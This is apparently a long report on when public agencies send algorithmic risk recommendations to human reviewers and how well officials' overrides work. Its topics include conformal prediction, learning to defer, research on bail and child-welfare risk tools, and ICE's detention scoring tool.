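Chow's rule with an average error rate for reviewers still ignores which cases a reviewer handles well. Learning to defer estimates the reviewer's chance of a mistake in each case and compares it with the model's. Suppose a simple claim and one involving complicated business accounts both have a score of 0.40. Suspending either claim has an expected loss of 1.8 units, and paying it has a larger one. Caseworkers get 5 percent of claims like the simple one wrong and 30 percent of claims like the complicated one. Referral therefore has an expected loss of 1.23 units for the simple claim and 2.38 for the complicated one, so only the simple claim should go to a caseworker.

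The method needs past cases that include both the reviewer's decision and the true outcome. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most research considers one model and one person, and the rule for assigning cases is learned before the system goes into use. Newer work adds limits on workload.

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, compared these approaches using bank account applications and 50 simulated fraud analysts, each able to review a limited number of cases. The simplest system declined the highest-scoring 5 percent of applications, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until all had reached their limit, and accepted the rest. Two other systems assigned cases using predictions of each analyst's mistakes. The researchers added up each system's errors, weighting a missed fraud about 19 times as heavily as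 a wrongly declined application.

With a mixed team of analysts, the cost was 918 for the model alone, 746 to 768 for random assignment and 765 to 790 for the systems that modelled the analysts. Random assignment had the lowest cost in all 16 settings. Alves and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few frauds for the systems to learn which analysts were likely to miss them. Modelling the analysts helped when their behaviour was simpler, for example when they relied on only a few features. The analysts were computer programs, so the experiment is weak evidence about real fraud teams, but an agency with few reviewed cases has reason to start with random assignment.

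### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of plausible outcomes, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. An office could act when the set contains a single outcome and refer the case otherwise. The usual version has four steps:

1. Set aside calibration cases. The office takes 999 past claims with known outcomes that played no part in training the model.
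2. Give each one a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the model's prediction fitted the outcome. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A claim with a risk score of 0.30 gets 0.70 if it was an overpayment and 0.30 if it was correct.
3. Find a quantile. For a 90 percent guarantee, the office sorts the 999 scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.90 = 900. Suppose it is 0.65.
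4. Try both labels on the new claim, and keep each one whose nonconformity score would be at most 0.65. "Overpaid" stays if the risk score is at least 0.35, and "correct" stays if it is at most 0.65.

Claims scored below 0.35 therefore get the single label "correct", and those above 0.65 get "overpaid". Claims in between get both labels and go to a caseworker.

The guarantee requires the new claim and the calibration claims to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new claim's nonconformity score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the 999 calibration scores. It has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true label. The argument works for any model, but a poor model will produce more sets with both labels.

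*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) lists four possible results when there are two labels: either label alone, both or neither. The office's version would give neither label, an empty set, if the quantile were 0.40 and the risk score were between 0.40 and 0.60. This would only mean that the score was close to 0.50, though it might be mistaken for a warning about an unfamiliar case. The claimant with 20 employers, whose score was 0.99, would still get the single label "overpaid".

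The 90 percent is an average over all claims, so, like overall accuracy, it can hide complete failure on a rare kind of claim. Sets with both labels can't be wrong, so the errors concentrate among the claims the office decides automatically. If 30 percent of claims get both labels and the rest get one, a 10 percent error rate overall means about 14 percent of the single labels are wrong.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration samples the office might have drawn. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) points out that, with a large sample, the true rate falls below the target about half the time. With 999 calibration claims, any shortfall is usually small, because the true rate will usually be between 88 and 92 percent.

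The method also doesn't account for the cost of mistakes. A claim scored 0.20 gets the single label "correct", so the office pays it, even though paying has an expected cost of 1.4 units and a perfect review would cost 1. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the relationship between such guarantees and decision makers' goals as murky. But *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) presents evidence that people can make good use of the sets. With only two outcomes, though, a set containing both gives a caseworker less information than the risk score would.

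### Conformal prediction in a probation department

In *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) applied the method to 102,555 people who began probation in a large US city between 2009 and 2013. The department already used forecasts to decide how closely to supervise people. Its officers handled about 400 people each under low-intensity supervision, compared with about 150 normally.

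The researchers trained a model on half the records and used the other half for calibration. The model used 17 features, such as age and earlier arrests, to estimate each person's probability of no arrest, a nonviolent arrest and a violent arrest within two years. Missing a future violent arrest counted as about five times as bad as wrongly forecasting one for someone who would have no arrest, so the model forecast violence often. Of the 8,914 people it forecast would have a violent arrest, 31 percent had one.

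About three-quarters of people received exactly one label with a 70 percent guarantee, but nobody did with a 95 percent guarantee. One person had probabilities of 0.34 for no arrest, 0.27 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.38 for a violent arrest. Their 70 percent set contained "violent arrest" and "no arrest", and their 95 percent set contained all three outcomes. If a department referred everyone who didn't receive exactly one label, it would have to review every case to get the 95 percent guarantee.

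The forecasts of violence also had a serious weakness that the average did not show. At the 70 percent level, about 5,560 people, or 62 percent of those forecast to have a violent arrest, received that as their only label. Only 2,751 of all the forecasts of violence were correct, so at least half of these single labels must have been wrong.

Kuchibhotla and Berk also tried calibrating separately for each of the three forecast groups, which extends the guarantee to each group. At the 70 percent level, everyone forecast to have no arrest then received a single label, but nobody forecast to have a violent arrest did. This version is much safer for deciding whom to refer, but its guarantee can cover only groups that the developers define and have enough data for. Other researchers have proved that a guarantee for every combination of features is generally impossible with a finite sample.

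The researchers defend exchangeability by arguing that different judges handled the cases separately and that law and procedure changed little in those years. This argument is reasonable for the same city and period. A department that moved the model to another city, or kept using it after sentencing law changed, would need a new argument and probably new calibration cases.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

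Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured what happens when exchangeability fails. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The task was to predict quantities such as the strength of concrete and give a range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. On randomly chosen test cases, the conformal methods' coverage (the share of ranges that contained the true value) was at least 94.6 percent on every dataset. They then used cases beyond the training range or from new conditions, such as an engine fault missing from the training data. For the 11 methods that always gave an answer, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent.

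The other method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If frequent movers are four times as common in the seaside town as in the calibration data, each frequent mover in the calibration data gets a weight of 4. When too few calibration cases resemble the new ones, the method gives no prediction. This happened for 85 percent of the hardest cases on average. Coverage stayed close to 95 percent on most of the rest, but on the concrete data it was only 67 percent for the few cases that received a prediction.

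For a claimant far outside the training range, the system should decline to make a recommendation, because that sends the case to a person. But the weights correct only for a different mix of features. If frequent moves indicate less risk in the seaside town than in the cities, the model will still overstate frequent movers' risk even when they are given more weight, and Lawal and colleagues confirm that the method cannot detect such a change.

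### Spending a fixed number of reviews

An office that can review only a limited number of claims should start with those where a review saves the most. With perfect reviewers, these are the claims scored closest to the 0.30 threshold. Reviewing claims in this order leaves out confident errors, such as the 0.99 score for the claimant with 20 employers.

*PairAudit* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) looks for such errors without replacing the whole review queue. In its examples from computer security, a model classifies network activity as an attack or as harmless, and staff can check a tenth of it. The usual queue starts with the model's least confident classifications. PairAudit searches outside that queue for items whose classification is surprising given how the model classified the items connected to them.

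With 1,000 reviews available, the system proposes replacing 333 items in the queue with 333 of these. Staff first check 25 random pairs, each with one item from each list, and compare the number of errors in the two lists. The system makes the remaining replacements if the estimated probability that they would lead to more corrected errors is at least 95 percent, and cancels the plan if that probability is below 5 percent. Otherwise, staff check more pairs. All these checks count towards the 1,000 reviews.

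| Security dataset | Errors corrected by the usual queue | Errors corrected by PairAudit |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW | 225 | 328 |
| CICIDS | 1,098 | 1,887 |
| X-IIoTID | 440 | 781 |
| TON | 383 | 463 |

Most of the gain came from kinds of attack missing from the training data. In a control test on a network of physics researchers, the replacements would have made the queue worse. The trial checks showed this early, and PairAudit corrected 1,097 errors, while the usual queue corrected 1,120. An older ranking method corrected more errors than PairAudit on two of the four security datasets but fewer than the usual queue on two others.

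Tao and Jiang selected the tasks retrospectively, and they assumed in their tests that reviewers never err, that every review costs the same and that all errors are equally bad. A benefits office would also need meaningful links between claims. It could use shared addresses or employers, but it would then be investigating some people because of their neighbours or colleagues. The trial comparison doesn't depend on those links, so an office could use it to test whether an OOD detector finds more wrong recommendations than the office's existing queue.

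### Rationing overrides

Officials can also be limited in how often they override recommendations. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who can make only K overrides in T periods. The best strategy is to override only when the benefit is at least the expected value of saving that override for later.

Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two cases to come, each with an even chance that the recommendation is already right. If overriding a wrong recommendation always gains 4 units, saving the override for the last case gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 units on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first case if that recommendation is wrong. Suppose instead that overriding gains 1 unit for 90 percent of wrong recommendations and 31 units for the other 10 percent. The average gain is still 4 and saving the override is still worth 2, but the caseworker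 should now leave a 1-unit mistake in the first case uncorrected. The best strategy therefore depends on the shape of the distribution of gains. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by the same number does not change how often the caseworker should override.

A quota on overrides therefore makes a caseworker knowingly accept some wrong recommendations. If a few errors are serious, it makes sense to accept more of the small ones so that an override is available for a serious one. This is reasonable if each override uses up something scarce, such as a place in supported housing. If the limit exists only to keep staff in line with the model, overrides are scarce only because the office limits them.

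Pokharel and colleagues compared the theory with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used their own judgement to place households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The researchers therefore used a small decision tree to reconstruct the usual rule and counted departures from it as overrides. For each household that had left transitional housing in the past week, the odds of a caseworker sending a household to a shelter when the rule predicted transitional housing were about 5 percent lower. The odds of any override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

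The link with free places fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people use housing when it is available. The Monday effect could come from staffing or from a different mix of cases after the weekend. These caseworkers did not have a fixed number of overrides, and the records do not show how much any household gained from an override.

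## Whether officials correct the model in unusual cases

Sending unusual cases to officials helps only if officials decide them better than the model would. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, but he also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Research since then has mostly favoured formulas, but little of it covers the rare cases in which an official has the best reason to override one.

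### The broken leg

Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 0.90 probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who then learns that he broke his leg this morning should abandon that estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data, but a person can see without data how a broken leg would affect his plans.

The woman whose employer closed is a broken-leg case, since a caseworker who reads the letter in her file might lower the probability of an overpayment from 0.42 to 0.05. Bayes' theorem shows how strong such a fact has to be. If the odds of an overpayment are p/(1 − p), then

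odds after = odds before × P(fact | overpaid) / P(fact | paid correctly),

where both probabilities refer to claimants with the same record. The threshold of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.43, and a score of 0.42 to odds of 0.72. A fact therefore reverses the recommendation to suspend if it is at least 1.7 times as common among correctly paid claimants as among overpaid ones. For a score of 0.60, it has to be 3.5 times as common. The caseworker's estimate of 0.05 implies that a letter like this is about 14 times as common among the correctly paid. A polite manner on the phone might be 1.1 times as common, which is too weak to change either recommendation.

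This calculation assumes the score is right for the record. For the claimant with 20 employers, whom logistic regression scored at 0.99, a fact would have to be 231 times as common among correctly paid claimants. But that 0.99 came from extending a line far beyond the data, so a caseworker has good reason to set it aside and start again from the wage reports. In the seaside town, the scores are too high for everyone who moves often, and the office would do better to correct them for the whole town than to rely on each caseworker to override them.

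Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl answered the broken-leg argument in their 1989 article *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*. They argued that people who are free to make exceptions make too many, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

Suppose the model's recommendations are right for 850 of 1,000 claims, and 20 of the 150 errors involve a decisive fact like the employer's letter. A caseworker who overrides only those 20 raises the number of correct decisions to 870. If she also overrides 80 claims that merely seem exceptional to her, and the model is right about 68 of them, she corrects 32 errors and introduces 68. The total falls to 814, which is lower than if she had followed every recommendation, even though she caught all 20 errors involving a decisive fact.

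### Formulas against experts

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces these comparisons back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

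In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students after interviewing them and reading test results and an eight-page personal form. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered 136 studies comparing formulas with experts, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to success at work. It counted a study as favouring one side if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By this standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the experts. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate.

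In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and some extra, and the formula never had more than they did. The experts' training and experience made little difference. The eight studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common, so Grove and Meehl attributed their results to chance and to the experts' extra information.

They also reject the objection that group statistics are irrelevant to a unique person, for much the same reason Mossman gives in his story about the pennies. A prisoner forced to play Russian roulette just once should still prefer a revolver with one bullet to one with five.

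Another objection is that a formula developed elsewhere may not suit the local population. Grove and Meehl reply that experts also trained elsewhere, and that a formula with a 20 percent advantage could lose half of that advantage and still outperform them. They sensibly advise anyone in doubt to count the formula's successes and failures over a few hundred local cases. Their reply is reasonable as long as the new population isn't very different, but when it is, the loss can be larger than they assumed. For example, in the TableShift tests, a model of public health insurance lost 14.5 points of accuracy on people whose disability status differed from that of the people it was trained on.

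The meta-analysis is strong evidence against replacing a good formula with unaided judgement across a whole caseload, but much weaker evidence about overrides in rare cases. The experts mostly made their own predictions instead of deciding when to override a formula, and a few cases that called for an override would hardly affect a study's result among hundreds of ordinary ones.

### Bail judges who override

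Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the effect of overrides in a large city on the US east coast. The city's risk tool adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest and recommends release or detention before trial. Judges see the recommendation along with information the tool doesn't use, including a detailed description of the charges. The law allows them to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so their goal is the same as the one the tool was designed for.

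A judge may override simply because she is more lenient than the tool's designers, which is not a mistake in prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if she had released the 80 with the lowest scores. The difference is

ΔM = M(judge) − M(tool at the same release rate),

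where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. A positive value means that her choice of whom to release made matters worse.

This comparison faces the selective labels problem, since the records contain no outcomes for the defendants a judge detained. The city assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, 10 percent of those released commit misconduct under judges who release 80 percent, and 11 percent do under judges who release 90 percent. Extending this trend to a judge who released everyone gives an estimate of 12 percent for the whole group. The findings depend heavily on this step, because without it the records are compatible with anything from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the tool. The researchers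 tried several ways of extending the trend and got similar results.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 percent could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the sample contained 62 judges, so the 10 percent who beat the tool were only about six people.

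The two groups of judges overrode about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. They also had similar years of experience. A court therefore couldn't identify the good judges by counting their overrides. The researchers found these differences:

| | Judges who beat the tool | Judges who did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work in law enforcement | Much less common | More common |
| Conditions they set for release | More often treatment or counselling | More often a cash payment |
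| After another released defendant was arrested for serious violence | Reacted less | Detained many more low-risk defendants |
| Factors they ranked highly in a survey on cash bail | Mental health, drug use, finances | Race and other demographic factors |

To find out whether the judges' extra information helped, the researchers built a model that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, so their extra information was useful. The other judges did worse than their model, so the extra information, or the way they used it, made their decisions worse. The emergency physicians in the study by Alur's group also had useful information that wasn't in the risk score, but they were less accurate than a simple rule based on the score.

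These results concern overrides in general. The study's closest evidence on broken-leg cases comes from a box on the report where court staff can note aggravating factors that the tool ignores. Staff used it in about 10 percent of cases, mostly because they thought the defendant might harm someone. The weaker judges gave these warnings too little weight and gave too much to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

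The same pattern appears in other fields that Angelova and colleagues review. Hiring managers who more often override test-based recommendations hire worse employees, and most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat have no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

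### When the displayed score is wrong

A technical fault in Pennsylvania provided a rare test of whether officials notice a wrong score. In 2016, Allegheny County gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each report of possible maltreatment from 1 to 20. Staff decide whether the county should investigate. If the tool rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it displays a flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report. The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the correct figures, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

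*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) was the first study of this accident. A fuller version by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared 12,680 reports from before the tool's introduction with 10,946 from afterwards. The tool clearly influenced decisions. The share of reports that staff sent for investigation rose from 65 to 77 percent where the correct score called for a flag, and fell from 61 to 49 percent for other reports.

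Staff did not rely only on the displayed score. When it was too low, the odds that they ordered an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as for reports with the same correct score and no error. The odds that those investigations led to services for the family or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high, so staff seem to have been right to worry about these children. Staff also investigated more often in the 41 cases where the tool displayed a flag by mistake, and those investigations led to services less often. This suggests that the flag swayed them, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

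Staff had several advantages. They could still look up the correct records and heard the details of the call, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Few of the scores were wrong by more than five points. The fault also affected some kinds of report more than others, so the reports with low scores may have been more serious in ways that any experienced worker would have noticed. The study is good evidence that officials can catch a data error when they have the correct data, but for a claimant with 20 employers there is no correct score to look up.

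Officials may also catch errors in only one direction. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Maryland courts, where clerical mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but they became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low.

### Unfamiliar cases in the laboratory

Only one of these studies deliberately compares familiar cases with unfamiliar ones. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran randomised experiments in which people made predictions with a model's help. Two of the three datasets involved predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and the third involved guessing someone's profession from a short biography. The researchers created unfamiliar cases by leaving a group out of the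 training data. For example, a model might learn from older defendants and then make predictions about younger ones.

On familiar cases, people using the model were less accurate than the model alone in all three datasets. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, and they occasionally did slightly better than the model when predicting reoffending. The smaller gap only modestly supports human review, because the gap can shrink when the model gets worse, even if people don't improve.

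When predicting reoffending, people accepted fewer of the model's wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants than about familiar ones. But they also accepted fewer of its predictions about unfamiliar defendants overall, so general scepticism may explain some of the difference. With the biographies, by contrast, people agreed with the model more often on unfamiliar cases.

Some participants could change a fact about the defendant and see how the prediction changed. They found the model more useful, but their decisions did not improve. They paid more attention to age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. The participants were crowdworkers without an official's training or a full case file. An official would have both, but the full file might also contain more misleading details to overreact to.

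### Caseworkers who set the score aside

Recordings of child welfare meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, show how officials explain their disagreements with a model. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment. After their initial discussion, teams chosen at random looked at a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of removal from home within two years.

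When the score agreed with the caseworkers' view, they said so and moved on. They ignored scores near the middle of the scale, which one caseworker called "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. A team could have chosen a percentage above which it would investigate, but none did.

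When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they usually thought the tool was wrong. They suspected that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular facts such as alcohol use, and that it didn't account for context. In one case, they thought a score was too high because it reflected earlier allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. In another, the child had just been injured, but they said the score would have been 1 without the family's earlier record.

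The caseworkers' central complaint was correct, since the tool by design leaves out everything in the current report. But they never questioned scores that matched their own judgment, even though those scores left out just as much. Someone who looks for missing context only after a disagreement will always find some, much as the reply to the broken-leg argument predicts.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of the score. In both, the team had intended to close the report, but saw a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other) and decided that someone should look into it. Across all the reports, the score and the decision were not significantly associated. The study didn't follow the children, so the transcripts don't show whether the caseworkers were right to disagree. It also took place in one county soon after the tool arrived, when few staff understood how the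 scores worked.

Larger studies have measured how access to a score affects officials' decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a very similar tool in a large county in the western United States. For technical reasons, teams could see its scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. The researchers compared morning and afternoon decisions using about 130,000 observations, each covering one child in one report. They conclude that access made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports and more likely to choose a less intrusive response. It did not affect decisions on high-risk reports, and the effects faded over time.

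This evidence is fairly weak. The overall effect on investigations was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and the paper's analyses give opposite results for low-risk reports. The county's records from before the tool was introduced don't show which session handled each report, so the researchers couldn't check whether the morning and afternoon teams were already diverging. Vaithianathan works at the research centre that helped develop the Douglas County tool, so she had no obvious reason to play down its effects.

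The paper also found that decisions based on the scores would have predicted removals from home better than the staff's decisions did. The staff may still have been right, because the tool predicts removal over the next two years, whereas the legal test is whether there is serious abuse or imminent danger now. A caseworker may have good reason to close a high-scoring report if the allegation is trivial.

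Access to a score had clearer benefits in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 referred children over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. Little changed for other children, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Officials can therefore use a score well when they are free to ignore it, although the trial did not measure whether individual overrides were correct.

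### Following the model too readily

Automation bias is a tendency to follow a system even when other available information shows that it is wrong. An official might suspend a payment without reading a letter that explains the claimant's situation, or fail to look into a case because no warning appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a useful system after seeing it make a mistake. Both would harm claimants with unusual circumstances, because officials with automation bias would miss exceptional facts that justify overriding the model, while those with algorithm aversion would see such facts even in ordinary cases.

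A high rate of agreement between judges and a risk tool is not enough to show automation bias, because judges often reach the same conclusion on their own. In one trial covered by *Man and machine*, judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, 70 percent of the time. But *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed early data from the first randomised trial of that tool, found that showing it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions.

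Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias more directly in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They gave people a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the prediction when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from an expert, including the 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment.

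The researchers also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in a sample of citizens, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but not among the civil servants. The experiment with civil servants took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually careful.

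American courts show signs of selective adherence. A 2019 study by the economist Alex Albright, cited by Fogliato and colleagues, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was black. In Allegheny County, by contrast, human discretion reduced a racial gap. Staff investigated 62 percent of reports involving black children and 53 percent of others. If the county had investigated the same number of reports in strict order of score, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent. The difference between the two findings suggests that an agency should examine its own overrides instead of assuming which way they are biased, though neither finding shows which decisions were correct.

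### What makes an override helpful

An override is most likely to help when the official knows a specific fact that the model lacks and can explain why it changes the risk. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) recommends allowing overrides when data errors or unusual facts make the rule unreliable. It also cites a study in which simple decision trees with only a few questions could accurately reproduce British bail decisions. Officials who usually rely on only a few factors may overlook an unusual fact even when it is in the file.

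Investigating an unusual case takes time. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about four and a half on the report itself. Those minutes covered several people's contributions. Research cited by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that people rely more on automated advice when they are under time pressure or their tasks are complex. An office that adds a warning about unusual cases without allowing more time to investigate them may therefore get few useful overrides.

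A warning also has to make sense to the people who receive it. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, interviewed 12 of Allegheny County's hotline staff about possible changes to their tool. One design used the number of similar past cases to show the uncertainty in a score that came from the case being unusual. Staff welcomed changes that would help them understand the score or add context to it, but in many of the conversations they were uncomfortable with the idea of judging a family by comparison with earlier ones. A nearest-neighbour detector depends on that comparison, so an explanation such as "few similar families" might not persuade them to look more closely.

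Whether officials correct a model can depend as much on their incentives as on their information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. The results are consistent with judges feeling safer because they could share the blame for a bad outcome. A judge who overrides such a recommendation takes on the whole risk of blame, so she might follow one that she thinks is wrong.

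Closer public scrutiny doesn't necessarily make officials better at correcting the model. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon after the vote, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges seem to have been protecting themselves from criticism more than improving their predictions.

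Officials also need to learn how their overrides turn out, and many never do. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but she cannot find out whether someone she detained would have caused trouble. She could learn from this one-sided feedback to override the model in favour of detention, whether or not doing so makes her more accurate. Such feedback may help explain why experience made so little difference in the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed.

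An agency can count its own successful overrides where it can establish the outcomes, but reliable results take a long time. Suppose a caseworker is right in 30 of 50 overrides. Wilson's formula gives a range of about 46 to 72 percent for her true success rate, so she might be doing no better than chance. If she is right in 120 of 200, the range is about 53 to 67 percent, which rules that out. A busy office might collect 200 ordinary disagreements in a year or two. Real broken-leg cases are so rare that one caseworker might meet only a handful. To learn which kinds of exception are real, the office would have to pool similar overrides from many caseworkers, with the reason recorded for each.

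## Government tools that narrowed or removed the override

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) requires officers to give a written reason whenever they override its detention tool. ICE later revised the tool to match their decisions more closely, and the override rate fell by about two-thirds. In 2025, Australia's aged care department launched a tool whose results assessors cannot override.

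### How ICE's tool scored people

The Risk Classification Assessment recommends whether ICE should detain someone while the government tries to deport them. ICE began a pilot in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and was using the tool nationwide by the end of January 2013. The scoring rules stayed secret until two academics obtained them through a lawsuit. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, describe four steps:

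1. The officer asks about 11 kinds of vulnerability, including serious illness, pregnancy, caring for a child and having survived torture.
2. The tool checks ICE's databases to see whether the law requires detention.
3. It adds up points for danger to the public. In the first version, the charge that brought the person to ICE's attention added between 2 points (for a traffic offence) and 7 (for intentional homicide), and earlier convictions could add more. A charge of drink-driving or domestic violence counted as 7, even without a conviction.
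4. It adds up points for the risk of flight. Having no stable address added 2 points, and a final deportation order that was not under appeal added 5. An American spouse or child took off 2.

A public safety score of 0 to 4 was low, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high. A flight risk score of −5 or less was low, −4 to 1 medium, and 2 or more high. These points are not probabilities. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the factors and their weights but received none, so nobody outside the agency could tell how often people rated "medium" fled or committed crimes.

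The score for drink-driving is hard to explain as a measure of danger, because the tool treated the same offence as low severity when it calculated how much security a detainee needed.

The table shows the recommendation for each combination of the two risk levels, and how ICE later changed these recommendations. It covers people who had no recorded vulnerability or final deportation order and whom the law did not require ICE to detain. "Bond" means detention unless the person pays a sum set by ICE. The tool calculated this sum as $1,000 for each point in the two scores combined.

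| Public safety risk | Flight risk | 2012–13 | 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain |
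| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

A supervisor made the final decision in every case. "Supervisor decides" meant the tool gave no recommendation, so the supervisor could choose either way without recording or justifying an override. This was a form of referral, but middling scores triggered it, whether or not the case was unusual.

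The tool left out several facts that ICE said officers should consider, such as whether the person had arrived as a child and the conditions in their home country. Supervisors had to click on a link to see a list of these facts. Even when officers learned about a person's circumstances, the scoring might not allow for them. One training example described a man who had been close to a gang in his teens but had since distanced himself to support his siblings. ICE instructed officers in its manual to score him as a gang member, which added 7 points.

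The tool gave vulnerable people more protection. It recommended release if both their scores were low and otherwise left the decision to a supervisor. The exceptions were people whose detention the law required and people who had returned after being deported. In early figures, ICE released 27 percent of people with a recorded vulnerability, compared with about 10 percent of everyone it assessed. But it detained 63 percent of the vulnerable people it could legally have released.

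### The first 17 months

*U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)*, a 2015 report by the Office of Inspector General at DHS, ICE's parent department, covers 228,095 decisions from July 2012 to December 2013. The tool made no recommendation in 18.4 percent of cases, and officers overrode it in 21.9 percent. Among cases with a recommendation, the override rate was about 27 percent.

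| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Detained without bond | Offered bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 98% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Bond | 64,892 | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| Release | 1,558 | 16% | 17% | 67% |
| None | 41,971 | 42% | 29% | 30% |

Officers overrode a third of the recommendations to release but only 2 percent of those to detain without bond. This gap is not an entirely fair measure of their preference for detention. The tool recommended release in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and most people it recommended detaining without bond either fell under mandatory detention rules or had returned after deportation, which left officers less freedom to release them.

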